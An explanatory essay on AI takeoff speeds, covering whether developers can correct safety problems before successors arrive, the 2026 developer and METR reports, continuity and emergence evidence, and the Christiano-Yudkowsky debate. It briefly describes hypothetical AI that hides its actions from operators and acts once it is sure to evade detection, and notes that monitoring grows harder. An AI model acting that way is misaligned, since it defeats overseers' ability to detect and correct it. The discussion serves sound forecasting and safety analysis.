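# How Fast AI Takes Off, and Whether Developers Can Learn From Deployment in Time

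## What a transition plan assumes about the speed of AI progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental tasks about as well as people can, or better. Definitions vary. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a fairly strict one, in which automated systems outperform people on most tasks. There is no agreed test for when a system qualifies. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the most capable people at nearly all such tasks. The breadth matters because a system can be superhuman at mathematics or hacking and unremarkable elsewhere. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, suggests that AI could become superhuman in some areas long before it is superhuman in general.

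Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It could last weeks or decades. A transition plan is a published account of how a developer, a government or society should get safely from today's AI to superintelligence. Company safety policies, essays proposing legislation and scenarios from research groups can all serve as transition plans. Some writers state how long they expect takeoff to last, while others leave readers to infer it from how much time their safeguards need.

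Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what people intend and value. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI calls a system misaligned when its behaviour departs from relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. Its examples range from an assistant whose actions for a user have bad side effects to a system that undermines human control, and it says the consequences grow with the system's power. The document is one of the clearest statements by any developer of how a belief about the speed of AI progress shapes a safety strategy.

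Deployment means putting a model to practical use. In public deployment, customers use the model through an app or connect their own software to it. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use it, often to write code and run experiments for the next model. Internal deployment normally starts earlier, sometimes much earlier. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in autumn 2026. The Indian Express reported that the models speeding up Anthropic's research were ones the company had built over the previous six months and had not released, so anyone following only public releases would have seen older systems.

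### Three expectations and the plans that follow

OpenAI's document describes a change in how the company expects AI to progress. OpenAI used to picture AGI as a single moment when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, it made sense to rehearse for the moment and to treat present systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant, which is how OpenAI explains its initial decision to withhold GPT-2, an early language model. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, each system is informative about the next, and releasing it helps the company learn how to make its successor safe. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. Its release policy changed because its view of progress did, while its aims stayed much the same.

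A developer may instead expect its own models to take over the work of building their successors. When AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same, the process is usually called recursive self-improvement, though companies use the term loosely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some apply it to any feedback from AI into model development and others only to a process that AI runs by itself. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement, which needs no people, has not happened and is not inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter by an OpenAI employee, quotes Anthropic as disclosing in its filing for a stock-market listing that the company "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition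 of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for the extreme result, in which AI-driven research compresses years of advances into months or less. They conclude that policymakers must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because progress would move faster than ordinary policymaking. Release-and-learn fits badly with this expectation, because a company could develop several generations of models internally before the public had formed a view of the first.

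Some people think the first serious failure will be impossible to recover from, because an AI able to overpower its overseers would leave nobody in a position to correct the mistake. On this view, experience with weaker systems helps only if it carries over perfectly to that AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has long argued along these lines. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* describes a related fear, that humanity gives machines control of its fate once full recursive self-improvement starts. The plan that fits these views is to halt AI development, or at least to take no further step until someone can show that it is safe. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill in Congress to ban AI too powerful for people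 to control. Someone could also support a ban without expecting a sudden takeoff, because they think control will fail at any speed.

Real organisations do not fit neatly into these outlines. OpenAI had made the case for learning through release, but in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) it also proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. One reason it gave was that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. So a developer can trust gradual learning for today's systems and doubt that it will be enough for more capable ones.

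### What has to happen before the next system exists

All of these plans depend on a comparison of times. A safeguard works only if the evidence about it arrives, and people understand that evidence and act on it, before the next, more dangerous system exists. Write *d* for the time it takes a problem to show itself, *u* for the time to understand it, *a* for the time to put a remedy in place, and *g* for the gap until the next system. Correction keeps up when

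*d* + *u* + *a* < *g*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer builds a markedly more capable model every six months. A dangerous fault takes two months of use to surface, one month to diagnose and two months to fix, so the fix is ready after five months, a month before the next model. If research runs twice as fast but the fix still takes five months, the next model arrives after three months, two months before the fix. For those two months, the developer must either run the new model with the old flaw or hold it back.

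The gap ends when the new system exists, which is before customers receive it. Counting from one public launch to the next overestimates the gap, because the developer's staff may have been using the new model for months before its launch.

A case from 2026 illustrates the inequality. In August, Anthropic published a risk report that covered automated AI research, among other dangers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. By then, going by the dates in the Indian Express report, Anthropic had finished training two more models, one in August or September and the other in September or October. The publication date probably overstates the delay, because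 METR spent 11 weeks on its investigation and Anthropic's staff may have heard its doubts earlier. But the public did not see METR's judgement of the July models until after Anthropic had trained their successors.

Any of the three steps can be the slow one. Evidence may not reach the people who need it. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use research-automating systems internally first, and that much automation could happen without anyone outside seeing it. Evidence that does arrive can be hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential material the evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it. Even a well-understood result may not apply to later models. OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models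 or other training methods are useful but not definitive.

A developer that knows what to do may still hesitate because its rivals will not wait. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling a six-week postponement of his company's next model "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI said that its pause in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost".

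Safeguards need not fall behind in every field when AI progress speeds up, because AI can speed up safeguards too. In cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both largely digital, Chan and colleagues think the two could keep pace with each other. The prospects look worse in biology. AI might speed up the design of a virus and a vaccine equally, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. Chan and colleagues also note that AI could accelerate safety research, but that using AI systems reliably to oversee other AI systems remains an unsolved problem. Judging whether a plan works therefore requires comparing the estimated speed of takeoff with the speed of the particular safeguard.

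*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, by the research organisation Forethought, suggests that a developer work out how fast it could advance safely with its current processes and commit to going no faster, unless a demonstrably less cautious competitor would pull ahead.

### Speed, dates and difficulty

People who say "we have time" may mean that powerful AI is a long way off (a claim about timelines), that it will improve slowly enough for people to adjust once it arrives (takeoff speed), or that making it trustworthy will take little work (the difficulty of alignment). OpenAI takes a position on each in its document. The company expects AGI's transforming effects to begin within a few years and expects progress to come in gradual steps. It believes that greater intelligence can help to align superintelligence, though it says this is "not yet proven".

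A forecast of when AI will reach a milestone doesn't settle how fast it will improve afterwards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement, according to Mint. Mint says some people would then expect superintelligence soon, but that a self-improving AI would probably face speed limits, at least at first. Chan and colleagues also treat the question as unsettled, since research may get harder faster than the automated researchers get better. Somebody could accept Clark's estimate and still expect a takeoff lasting a decade. Conversely, if AGI had to wait until the 2040s for one missing idea while computing power kept growing, the first systems to use the idea might improve very quickly.

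A slow takeoff gives researchers more attempts at alignment but doesn't guarantee that any will succeed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that the company did not yet have an established plan for aligning superintelligence or a clear path to one (reported in Japanese in @IT's *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは*). That concern would apply whether takeoff took one year or fifteen. He also put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%.

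Fast AI progress could be dangerous even if alignment were easy. In an intelligence explosion, a state whose AI did exactly what its leaders wanted could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Chan and colleagues worry that its rivals might strike first to prevent that. OpenAI argued in November that even perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it went far enough beyond human understanding.

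The date of powerful AI determines how long developers have to prepare, and takeoff speed determines how long they have to correct mistakes afterwards. A plan that relies heavily on preparation can work despite a fast takeoff if powerful AI is far enough away, while one that relies on correction can work despite an early start if takeoff is slow. The more alignment work is needed, the more preparation and correction have to accomplish. Beliefs about the date and takeoff speed influence each other, since AI that does AI research both brings the date forward and speeds up the progress that follows, and a forecaster impressed by evidence of this will tend to revise both. But the evidence supports each belief to a different degree, and an argument for early AGI is not by itself an argument for a fast takeoff.

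### The position at the end of November 2026

Developers report that AI does a growing share of their research. Anthropic says AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, and that the share of its research and development done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI and Google report using AI in nearly all their technical work. These are the companies' own figures, though METR's outside study also found Anthropic's models improving at roughly twice their earlier pace. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked Congress for rules including speed limits. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before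 using a new frontier model to improve future AI. OpenAI called the same day for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Casar responded that slowing down alone was not enough.

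## What "gradual" and "sudden" mean: speed, continuity and thresholds

Amodei's proposed speed limits, and METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, both concern progress per unit of time. People who argue over whether takeoff will be "slow" or "fast" often have something else in mind. The two words cover at least four different properties:

- *Calendar speed* is the time between two levels of ability, for instance between human-level AI and superintelligence.
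- *Smoothness against time* is the degree to which ability keeps to its earlier trend from one year to the next, without leaping ahead of it.
- *Smoothness against inputs* leaves the calendar out. Ability rises steadily with the computing power, data and research effort that go into it, however quickly those grow.
- *Smoothness of consequences* concerns the outside world, and whether AI's effects on the economy, warfare or security build up or arrive together.

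In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how much calendar time they take. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post from a 2019 MIRI summer programme, he thought a slow takeoff would be reasonably safe because people would have time to coordinate and solve alignment.

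Later writers kept the word "slow" but used it to mean smooth, which caused years of confusion. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon complains of having long assumed that a slow takeoff takes more time than a fast one. A smooth takeoff may well take less time, because people are already using AI to build better AI at every stage, whereas in a sharp takeoff they probably don't apply AI seriously to AI development until near the end. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* also distinguishes how quickly AI improves around human level from how quickly its impact on the world grows.

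### Output, years of progress, and inputs

The best-known test for a slow takeoff is economic. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected world output to double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and likewise over eight years before two. His main reason was that people usually build a slightly worse version of a technology first. Even this "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, which the world economy has never achieved.

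Daniel Kokotajlo ran this test for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, using historical estimates of world output. He looked for any doubling of output that was not preceded by another that took at most four times as long. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though the second is less certain because the records are sparse. The industrial revolution was a slow takeoff by this standard.

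Economic output can lag far behind AI's abilities, though. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI grows faster than everything else but has no major effect until it is close to transforming the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everything except AI produces 100 units a year and grows by 3% annually, while AI-driven production starts at 0.3 units and multiplies by twenty every year. Total output goes from about 100 to 109 to 226. It more than doubles in the second year with no four-year doubling beforehand, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though AI-driven production grew at the same rate throughout.

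AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its example, a technology that has been gaining two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The investigation calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least 100. It calls one robust only if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation.

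In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base Google DeepMind's safety plan partly on *approximate continuity*. They assume that general AI capabilities scale fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. They don't assume the same about progress over time, because they think automated research could speed it up drastically.

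The word "approximate" allows for some surprises. Shah and his co-authors can accept a sudden improvement if it doesn't take a model from incapable to reliable in one step, if such surprises are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and if the improvement stays within a narrow skill. A model that suddenly excels at one skill is still limited by its weaknesses in others.

### Ten years of progress in one year

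Suppose a capability index gains 10 points every time research effort doubles. For a long time, effort doubles once a year, so the index gains 10 points a year. Then the developer hands its research to AI systems, and effort doubles ten times in a single year, a 1,024-fold increase. The index gains 100 points that year, as much as in the previous ten years combined, even though each doubling still adds 10 points.

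| Test | Applied to this year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues: smoothness against inputs | 10 points per doubling of effort, as before | Gradual |
| AI Impacts: years of earlier progress in one step | One release at the end of the year: ten years of progress less the year that passed | Nine years, too small to count as a discontinuity |
| Bostrom: time from human-level AI to superintelligence | One year, if the 100 points cover that distance | Moderate |
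| Christiano: a four-year doubling of output before a one-year doubling | Depends on how much earlier systems had already raised output | Slow or fast |

Such a year would not appear in AI Impacts' count, because the group was looking for jumps of at least ten years in technologies with decades or centuries of history. More frequent releases would make the year look smoother still. If the developer released a model every month, each would deliver ten months of progress in one month, a discontinuity of nine months.

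The results in the table also don't show whether the developer could correct its mistakes in time. Suppose it builds a new system for every 10 points. It used to have a year between systems and now has about five weeks, so if a fix takes five months, the developer will have built four newer systems by the time the fix is ready.

Daniel Filan raised this problem with Samuel Albanie, a co-author of the DeepMind plan, in the podcast interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. Albanie replied that the developer would keep testing how far ahead its safeguards could be trusted, and would run these checks more and more often. He agreed that AI systems would have to do much of the safety work. If the developer couldn't become confident enough in that arrangement, progress would have to stop. So in a year like this one, approximate continuity helps only if safety work speeds up along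 with everything else, or if somebody is willing to stop.

### When a steady improvement crosses a line

A steady trend can still produce a sudden result. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, attributes the clearest cases to the Atlantic Ocean. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across it, at about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. AI Impacts counts the flight as 351 years of progress, at the previous rate, in the speed at which a military payload could cross. Aircraft had already been improving for years, though. The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly what record-holding liners averaged in 1909, but it couldn't fly far enough to cross. Once planes had a range of about 1,600 miles, more than a decade of gradual gains in speed showed up in the transatlantic record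 all at once.

In 1957, intercontinental missiles cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to about 24 minutes. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Grace thinks that people who followed trends in rocketry could have predicted that delivery speed would jump as soon as rockets had the range.

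Dangerous AI abilities could work this way. A long cyberattack requires a system to find a weakness, exploit it, avoid detection and recover from its own errors. If the system improves steadily at all of these but remains poor at recovering from errors, most attacks fail. Once it recovers well enough, the earlier gains start to produce successful attacks. Shah and colleagues expect bottlenecks to limit the damage from a sudden improvement in one skill, which is reasonable while several bottlenecks remain but much less reassuring when only one is left.

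They consider threshold effects the most compelling argument for future jumps, and give the example of a level of coherence in reasoning that might unlock many new abilities together. They still expect the effect to be minimal, since many fields have thresholds but discontinuous progress is rare. Their closest example from AI is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps. It beats a direct answer only above a certain model size, but its average performance rises smoothly with size. This is somewhat reassuring about average performance, but in many harmful tasks, getting most of the way is useless. The same is true of a plane or cable crossing the Atlantic, and four of the ten clearest large jumps in Grace's list involve speed across the Atlantic.

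### Smooth inside, sudden outside

People outside a developer can see a sudden jump in capability even when its staff saw gradual progress. If a company's models improve steadily and it releases one every six months, the public receives six months of progress in a day. AI Impacts' method would record no discontinuity, because that progress took six months. But a hospital defending its network against the new model still has to deal with all six months of progress at once. If research also speeds up inside the company between releases, the next public model is well above the trend.

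Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026, shows how difficult it can be to tell gradual progress from sudden progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd compared two indices. Outside estimates put Mythos on trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. On Anthropic's own version, which probably contains more coding and multi-step tasks, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. A reader commented that both estimates came from the same Anthropic data, which weakens the comparison.

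Todd considered four explanations: chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that make models much better at long tasks, and AI that was already speeding up Anthropic's research. He found the first two most plausible, partly because Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. If he was right about the compute, Mythos's progress was gradual relative to its inputs, and outsiders were surprised because they couldn't see those inputs. He expected METR to find that Mythos would succeed half the time on tasks of around 40 hours. In May 2026 METR estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so the result didn't settle whether his forecast was right.

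Surprises can also begin outside the laboratory. Shah and his co-authors worry that someone could discover a new way to get more out of a model already on sale, such as a better method of prompting it or connecting it to tools. Millions of users could then have abilities that the developer never tested for and could not have foreseen from the trend inside the laboratory.

### How often technologies jump

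AI Impacts studied 38 technological trends in 21 areas, including ship size, explosives, bridge spans and the price of books, to estimate how common discontinuities are in technology generally, as a starting point for thinking about AI. It found that 63 separate events produced 88 discontinuities equal to at least ten years of progress at previous rates, 39 of them equal to at least a century. Many of these were based on sparse or noisy data. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with a well-established trend. They included nuclear weapons, which jumped about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per unit of weight, and a superconducting material discovered in 1987.

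About a third of the trends contained at least one of these large, clear jumps, which accounted for 14% of all the progress measured. The jumps occurred only about once in every thousand years of trend. The researchers describe the one-third figure as a loose upper bound, and it is probably too high for technology in general, because they picked trends they suspected had jumps. But they covered some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

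The results depend on which curve the researchers expected a trend to follow. The *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had been hyperbolic, which fits the earlier data better. Grace expected others to find many small errors, but she would have been surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three.

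Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a ten-year discontinuity. The best chess programs improved so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, although that trend rests on just two earlier years of competition results. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts found no argument that convinced it a large jump is more likely in AI than in technologies generally, where such jumps are very rare, but it treated the question as open.

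Shah and colleagues take the rarity of jumps as support for approximate continuity. They argue that when thousands of researchers work on many separate problems, one breakthrough doesn't move the total much. This evidence is somewhat indirect, since AI Impacts measured progress over time rather than against money or effort. If anything, measuring over time may exaggerate how often technologies jump relative to those inputs. The Manhattan Project, for example, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The greater weakness is that bridges and steamships didn't help to design their successors, so the historical record can't show how a technology progresses when it helps to design the next version.

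Grace also noticed that changes in the rate of progress tended to coincide with discontinuities. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those at least one coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a discontinuity is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

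Language models once looked like an exception to this smoothness. In 2022 Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that therefore could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a number of tasks, scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. If that were the normal pattern, testing one model would reveal little about the dangers of the next.

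Shah and his co-authors review the arguments that followed. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues showed that most apparent cases of sudden improvement in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, involved just two ways of scoring, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If a model must get every word of a ten-word answer right and has a 50% chance on each word, it succeeds 0.1% of the time. At 70% it succeeds about 3% of the time, at 90% about 35%, and at 99% about 90%. Steady improvement on each word therefore produces a sharp rise in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues used measures that reward partial success, the trends became smoother and easier to predict.

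Work from 2024 mostly strengthened the case that abilities improve smoothly with scale. Ruan and colleagues pointed out that a graph of five models of vastly different sizes will look jumpy even if the underlying change is smooth. Their own method accurately predicted abilities that others had called emergent. They also found that one common factor, something like general competence, accounts for much of the variation in eight standard benchmarks and rises smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of computing power. Owen found that overall benchmark scores could be predicted across a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points, but that scores on individual tasks often could not. An error of 20 points is large for a developer that wants to know whether its next model will be dangerous.

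Shah and colleagues searched for cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step of scaling, and found only a few. Their examples are GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test that its designers chose because language models did badly at it. In both cases, the new model used at least roughly ten times as much training compute as the previous one. On most tasks with reported emergence, scores rose by 50 points or less.

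They do not claim that better measurement solves the problem. People who use a model to write software care whether the program runs, and that has no obvious smooth substitute. Similarly, a hacker needs an exploit that works, and one that is 80% correct may be useless. Researchers may also find the smooth measure only after the jump, when they know what to look for. Even if they find it earlier, it gives advance warning only if somebody has already worked out which value corresponds to a working exploit.

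Many of these studies also compared models of different sizes while keeping everything else the same. Shah and colleagues caution that improvements in tools, or in the training done after a model's initial training, might produce larger jumps. Developers were about to make big changes in both areas.

### Did AI speed up when reasoning models arrived?

In late 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compares progress before and after their release on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark.

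Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked the predictions against later models, then added another data point and repeated. It favored curves that predicted the following six months well, which is a harder test than matching past data.

On three of the four measures, progress had clearly accelerated. Overall, two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models, which is the pattern Grace had noticed. But several other accelerating curves fit almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. This is a serious problem for planning, because a steeper straight line and a curve that keeps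 getting steeper can look alike for a year or two and then diverge enormously.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their training on conditions like these. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those subjects, which makes it much easier to train models by rewarding correct answers. Progress may have sped up less in fields where answers are harder to check.

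None of this contradicts approximate continuity. Epoch AI plotted ability against dates, and in the same few months developers had begun to use much more computing power to answer each question and to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning in training. The acceleration might disappear on a graph that accounted for those inputs. It would still matter to a developer that had planned its safety work around the earlier trend, because on the three faster measures the same gain now took between a third and a half as long as before.

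## The 2018 to 2021 dispute over slow and fast takeoff, and its effect on MIRI and the laboratories

Most of this evidence about language models appeared after the two sides had formed. The disagreement goes back to a 2008 debate between economist Robin Hanson, who expected gradual progress, and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a sudden leap. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over the gradualist side with his 2018 essay.

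In September 2021 Yudkowsky worked through that essay section by section, typing objections as he read, and then argued about them with Christiano until after midnight. MIRI published the transcript late that year, along with several follow-up conversations. Both men expected superintelligence to be overwhelmingly powerful, but they disagreed about the years before it. Christiano expected weaker systems to have transformed the world already, with economic growth passing through something like 30% a year on its way to far higher rates. Yudkowsky expected growth of about 5% a year until the day an AI killed everyone. If Christiano was right, governments would see very powerful AI at work before anything unstoppable existed, whereas Yudkowsky expected them to see little that would alarm them.

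### A slightly worse system comes first

Christiano's basic argument is that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first, and that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would produce growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.

Yudkowsky accepted the first step in some sense but called the second invalid, because two systems can have similar designs and very different effects. An hour before physicists at the University of Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, they had an almost identical one that produced hardly any power. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, contained few new ideas compared with earlier AI, but it still broke the trend in Go. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year before Bitcoin.

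He also argued that a small gain in ability can cross a threshold that changes what an AI has reason to do. An AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would expect to be caught, so it would do nothing suspicious. A slightly more capable AI, certain that it could hide everything, could act, and people operating the first AI would see few signs of what the second would do.

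The reactor analogy matters most for AI that improves AI. Christiano argued that AI mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't work so smoothly. If each neutron in a reactor leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and almost nothing is left after 10,000 generations. If the average is 1.001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations.

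The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't determine how fast the growth is. At a multiplication factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes about 700 generations to double. That looks sudden in a reactor because a generation lasts a fraction of a second. One round of AI research may take weeks or months, so if AI only just crosses the threshold, its progress could look unremarkable for a long time.

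Christiano replied that whatever a world-ending prototype could do, earlier systems could do practically the same thing more slowly. His argument didn't depend on how many components the systems shared. If one system could go from modest to overwhelming in a day, he said, another could have done it in a month several years earlier, and would have got there first. He expected AI at some point to double the speed of the whole field of AI research, then perhaps to double it again after six months, and again after three. On this view, AI overtakes human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, rather than only once it can double its abilities in ten seconds.

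Christiano made one exception. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds.

### Whether everyone is already pushing

The essay's other main argument is about competition. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that would only transform the world, and make enormous profits for those six months. Investors therefore take each opportunity as it appears, and nobody can get far ahead in one jump. Christiano guessed in 2021 that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on computer hardware research. He expected spending to reach trillions by the time AI became decisive.

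This also gave Christiano an explanation for AlphaGo. Progress in Go had depended on individual programmers until a large laboratory arrived with far more money, so a jump equal to a few years of progress did not surprise him. When he and Yudkowsky resumed the discussion on 20 September with Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, he still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. He asked Yudkowsky to picture a graph of chess engines' performance over time and consider whether neural networks made a noticeable jump in it. AI Impacts' finding that the best chess programs improved very evenly fits Christiano's view, though chess had attracted serious effort for decades and Go much less.

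Yudkowsky objected that even when many people invest in a field, few may pursue the approach that succeeds. Many people were investing in travel when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, and in military research when a few physicists thought of the atomic bomb. Companies were spending billions on better software when a team of about 15 people with access to Google's specialised chips built AlphaGo. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something that people could find out but few have, and argued that Christiano's essay assumes there will be none left on the way to AGI. He also thought the profit argument takes alignment for granted, because a company can't put its most powerful system to work for six months if it can't trust that system.

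The narrow gaps between leading American developers that Amodei described in 2026 fit Christiano's picture better than Yudkowsky's. A small test in the 2021 conversation went the other way. Yudkowsky asked how the chipmaker Nvidia could charge ten times its costs in a world where rivals quickly close every gap. Christiano guessed that the lead wouldn't last and predicted that Nvidia would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI. Fortune reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled to $96 billion by the summer of 2026. Revenue doesn't show what happened to the markup, but Nvidia's lead hadn't collapsed.

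Secrets were only part of Yudkowsky's argument. He could also imagine AGI coming from the most crowded area of research, with dozens of competitors adding small improvements, and he still expected a sudden and fatal end in that case.

### Chimpanzees and people

Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours and similar in structure, yet they have almost no technology. If tripling the size of an ape's brain and adjusting it slightly was enough to make nuclear engineering possible, a modest increase in scale might turn a nearly useless AI into a decisive one. Christiano considered this the best argument against his view that takeoff would be slow.

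He answered that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and that technological ability was largely a side effect. A quality that nobody is optimising can change abruptly, as engineers often see in product features they weren't working on. AI developers will optimise for usefulness at every stage, so their equivalent of a chimpanzee should be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

He also argued that if you thought beforehand that there was a 25% chance evolution would produce such a jump even if intelligence normally improves smoothly, then seeing the jump can raise the odds that intelligence is inherently jumpy by a factor of four at most. Someone who started at 20% could end up at 50% at most. The argument is valid, but the limit of four depends on the 25% figure, which is invented. Yudkowsky thought that theories constructed to explain away the few awkward cases often deserve low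 prior probabilities, which would allow a much larger update.

He also read the evolutionary record differently. Chimpanzees are useless at engineering, he said, because their abilities aren't general. The human brain evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, yet it can also build nuclear plants. Evolution adds a few genes at a time, so he argued that some fairly small change to an ape's brain must open up an enormous range of new abilities. Such a change exists whatever evolution was selecting for, and AI developers could stumble on a similar one.

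*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay critiquing Christiano's answer, moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. That seems about right. Humans prove that very general intelligence is possible and that one route to it was abrupt, but not that AI developers will take that route before they build less general systems of great value. In 2021 Yudkowsky granted that something might exist between the shallow pattern-learning of GPT-3 and the depth of human thought, but said nobody had seen it. Today's models, which write most of Anthropic's code but still need people to direct much of the work, look a lot like that intermediate stage. This counts in Christiano's favour, although it doesn't rule out a jump from here.

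### Why they found so little to bet on

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events would catch gradualists "flatfooted", yet wouldn't say in advance what those events would be. As an example of such a prediction, Christiano said he expected revenue from Codex, the programming model OpenAI had just released, to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers adopted it everywhere.

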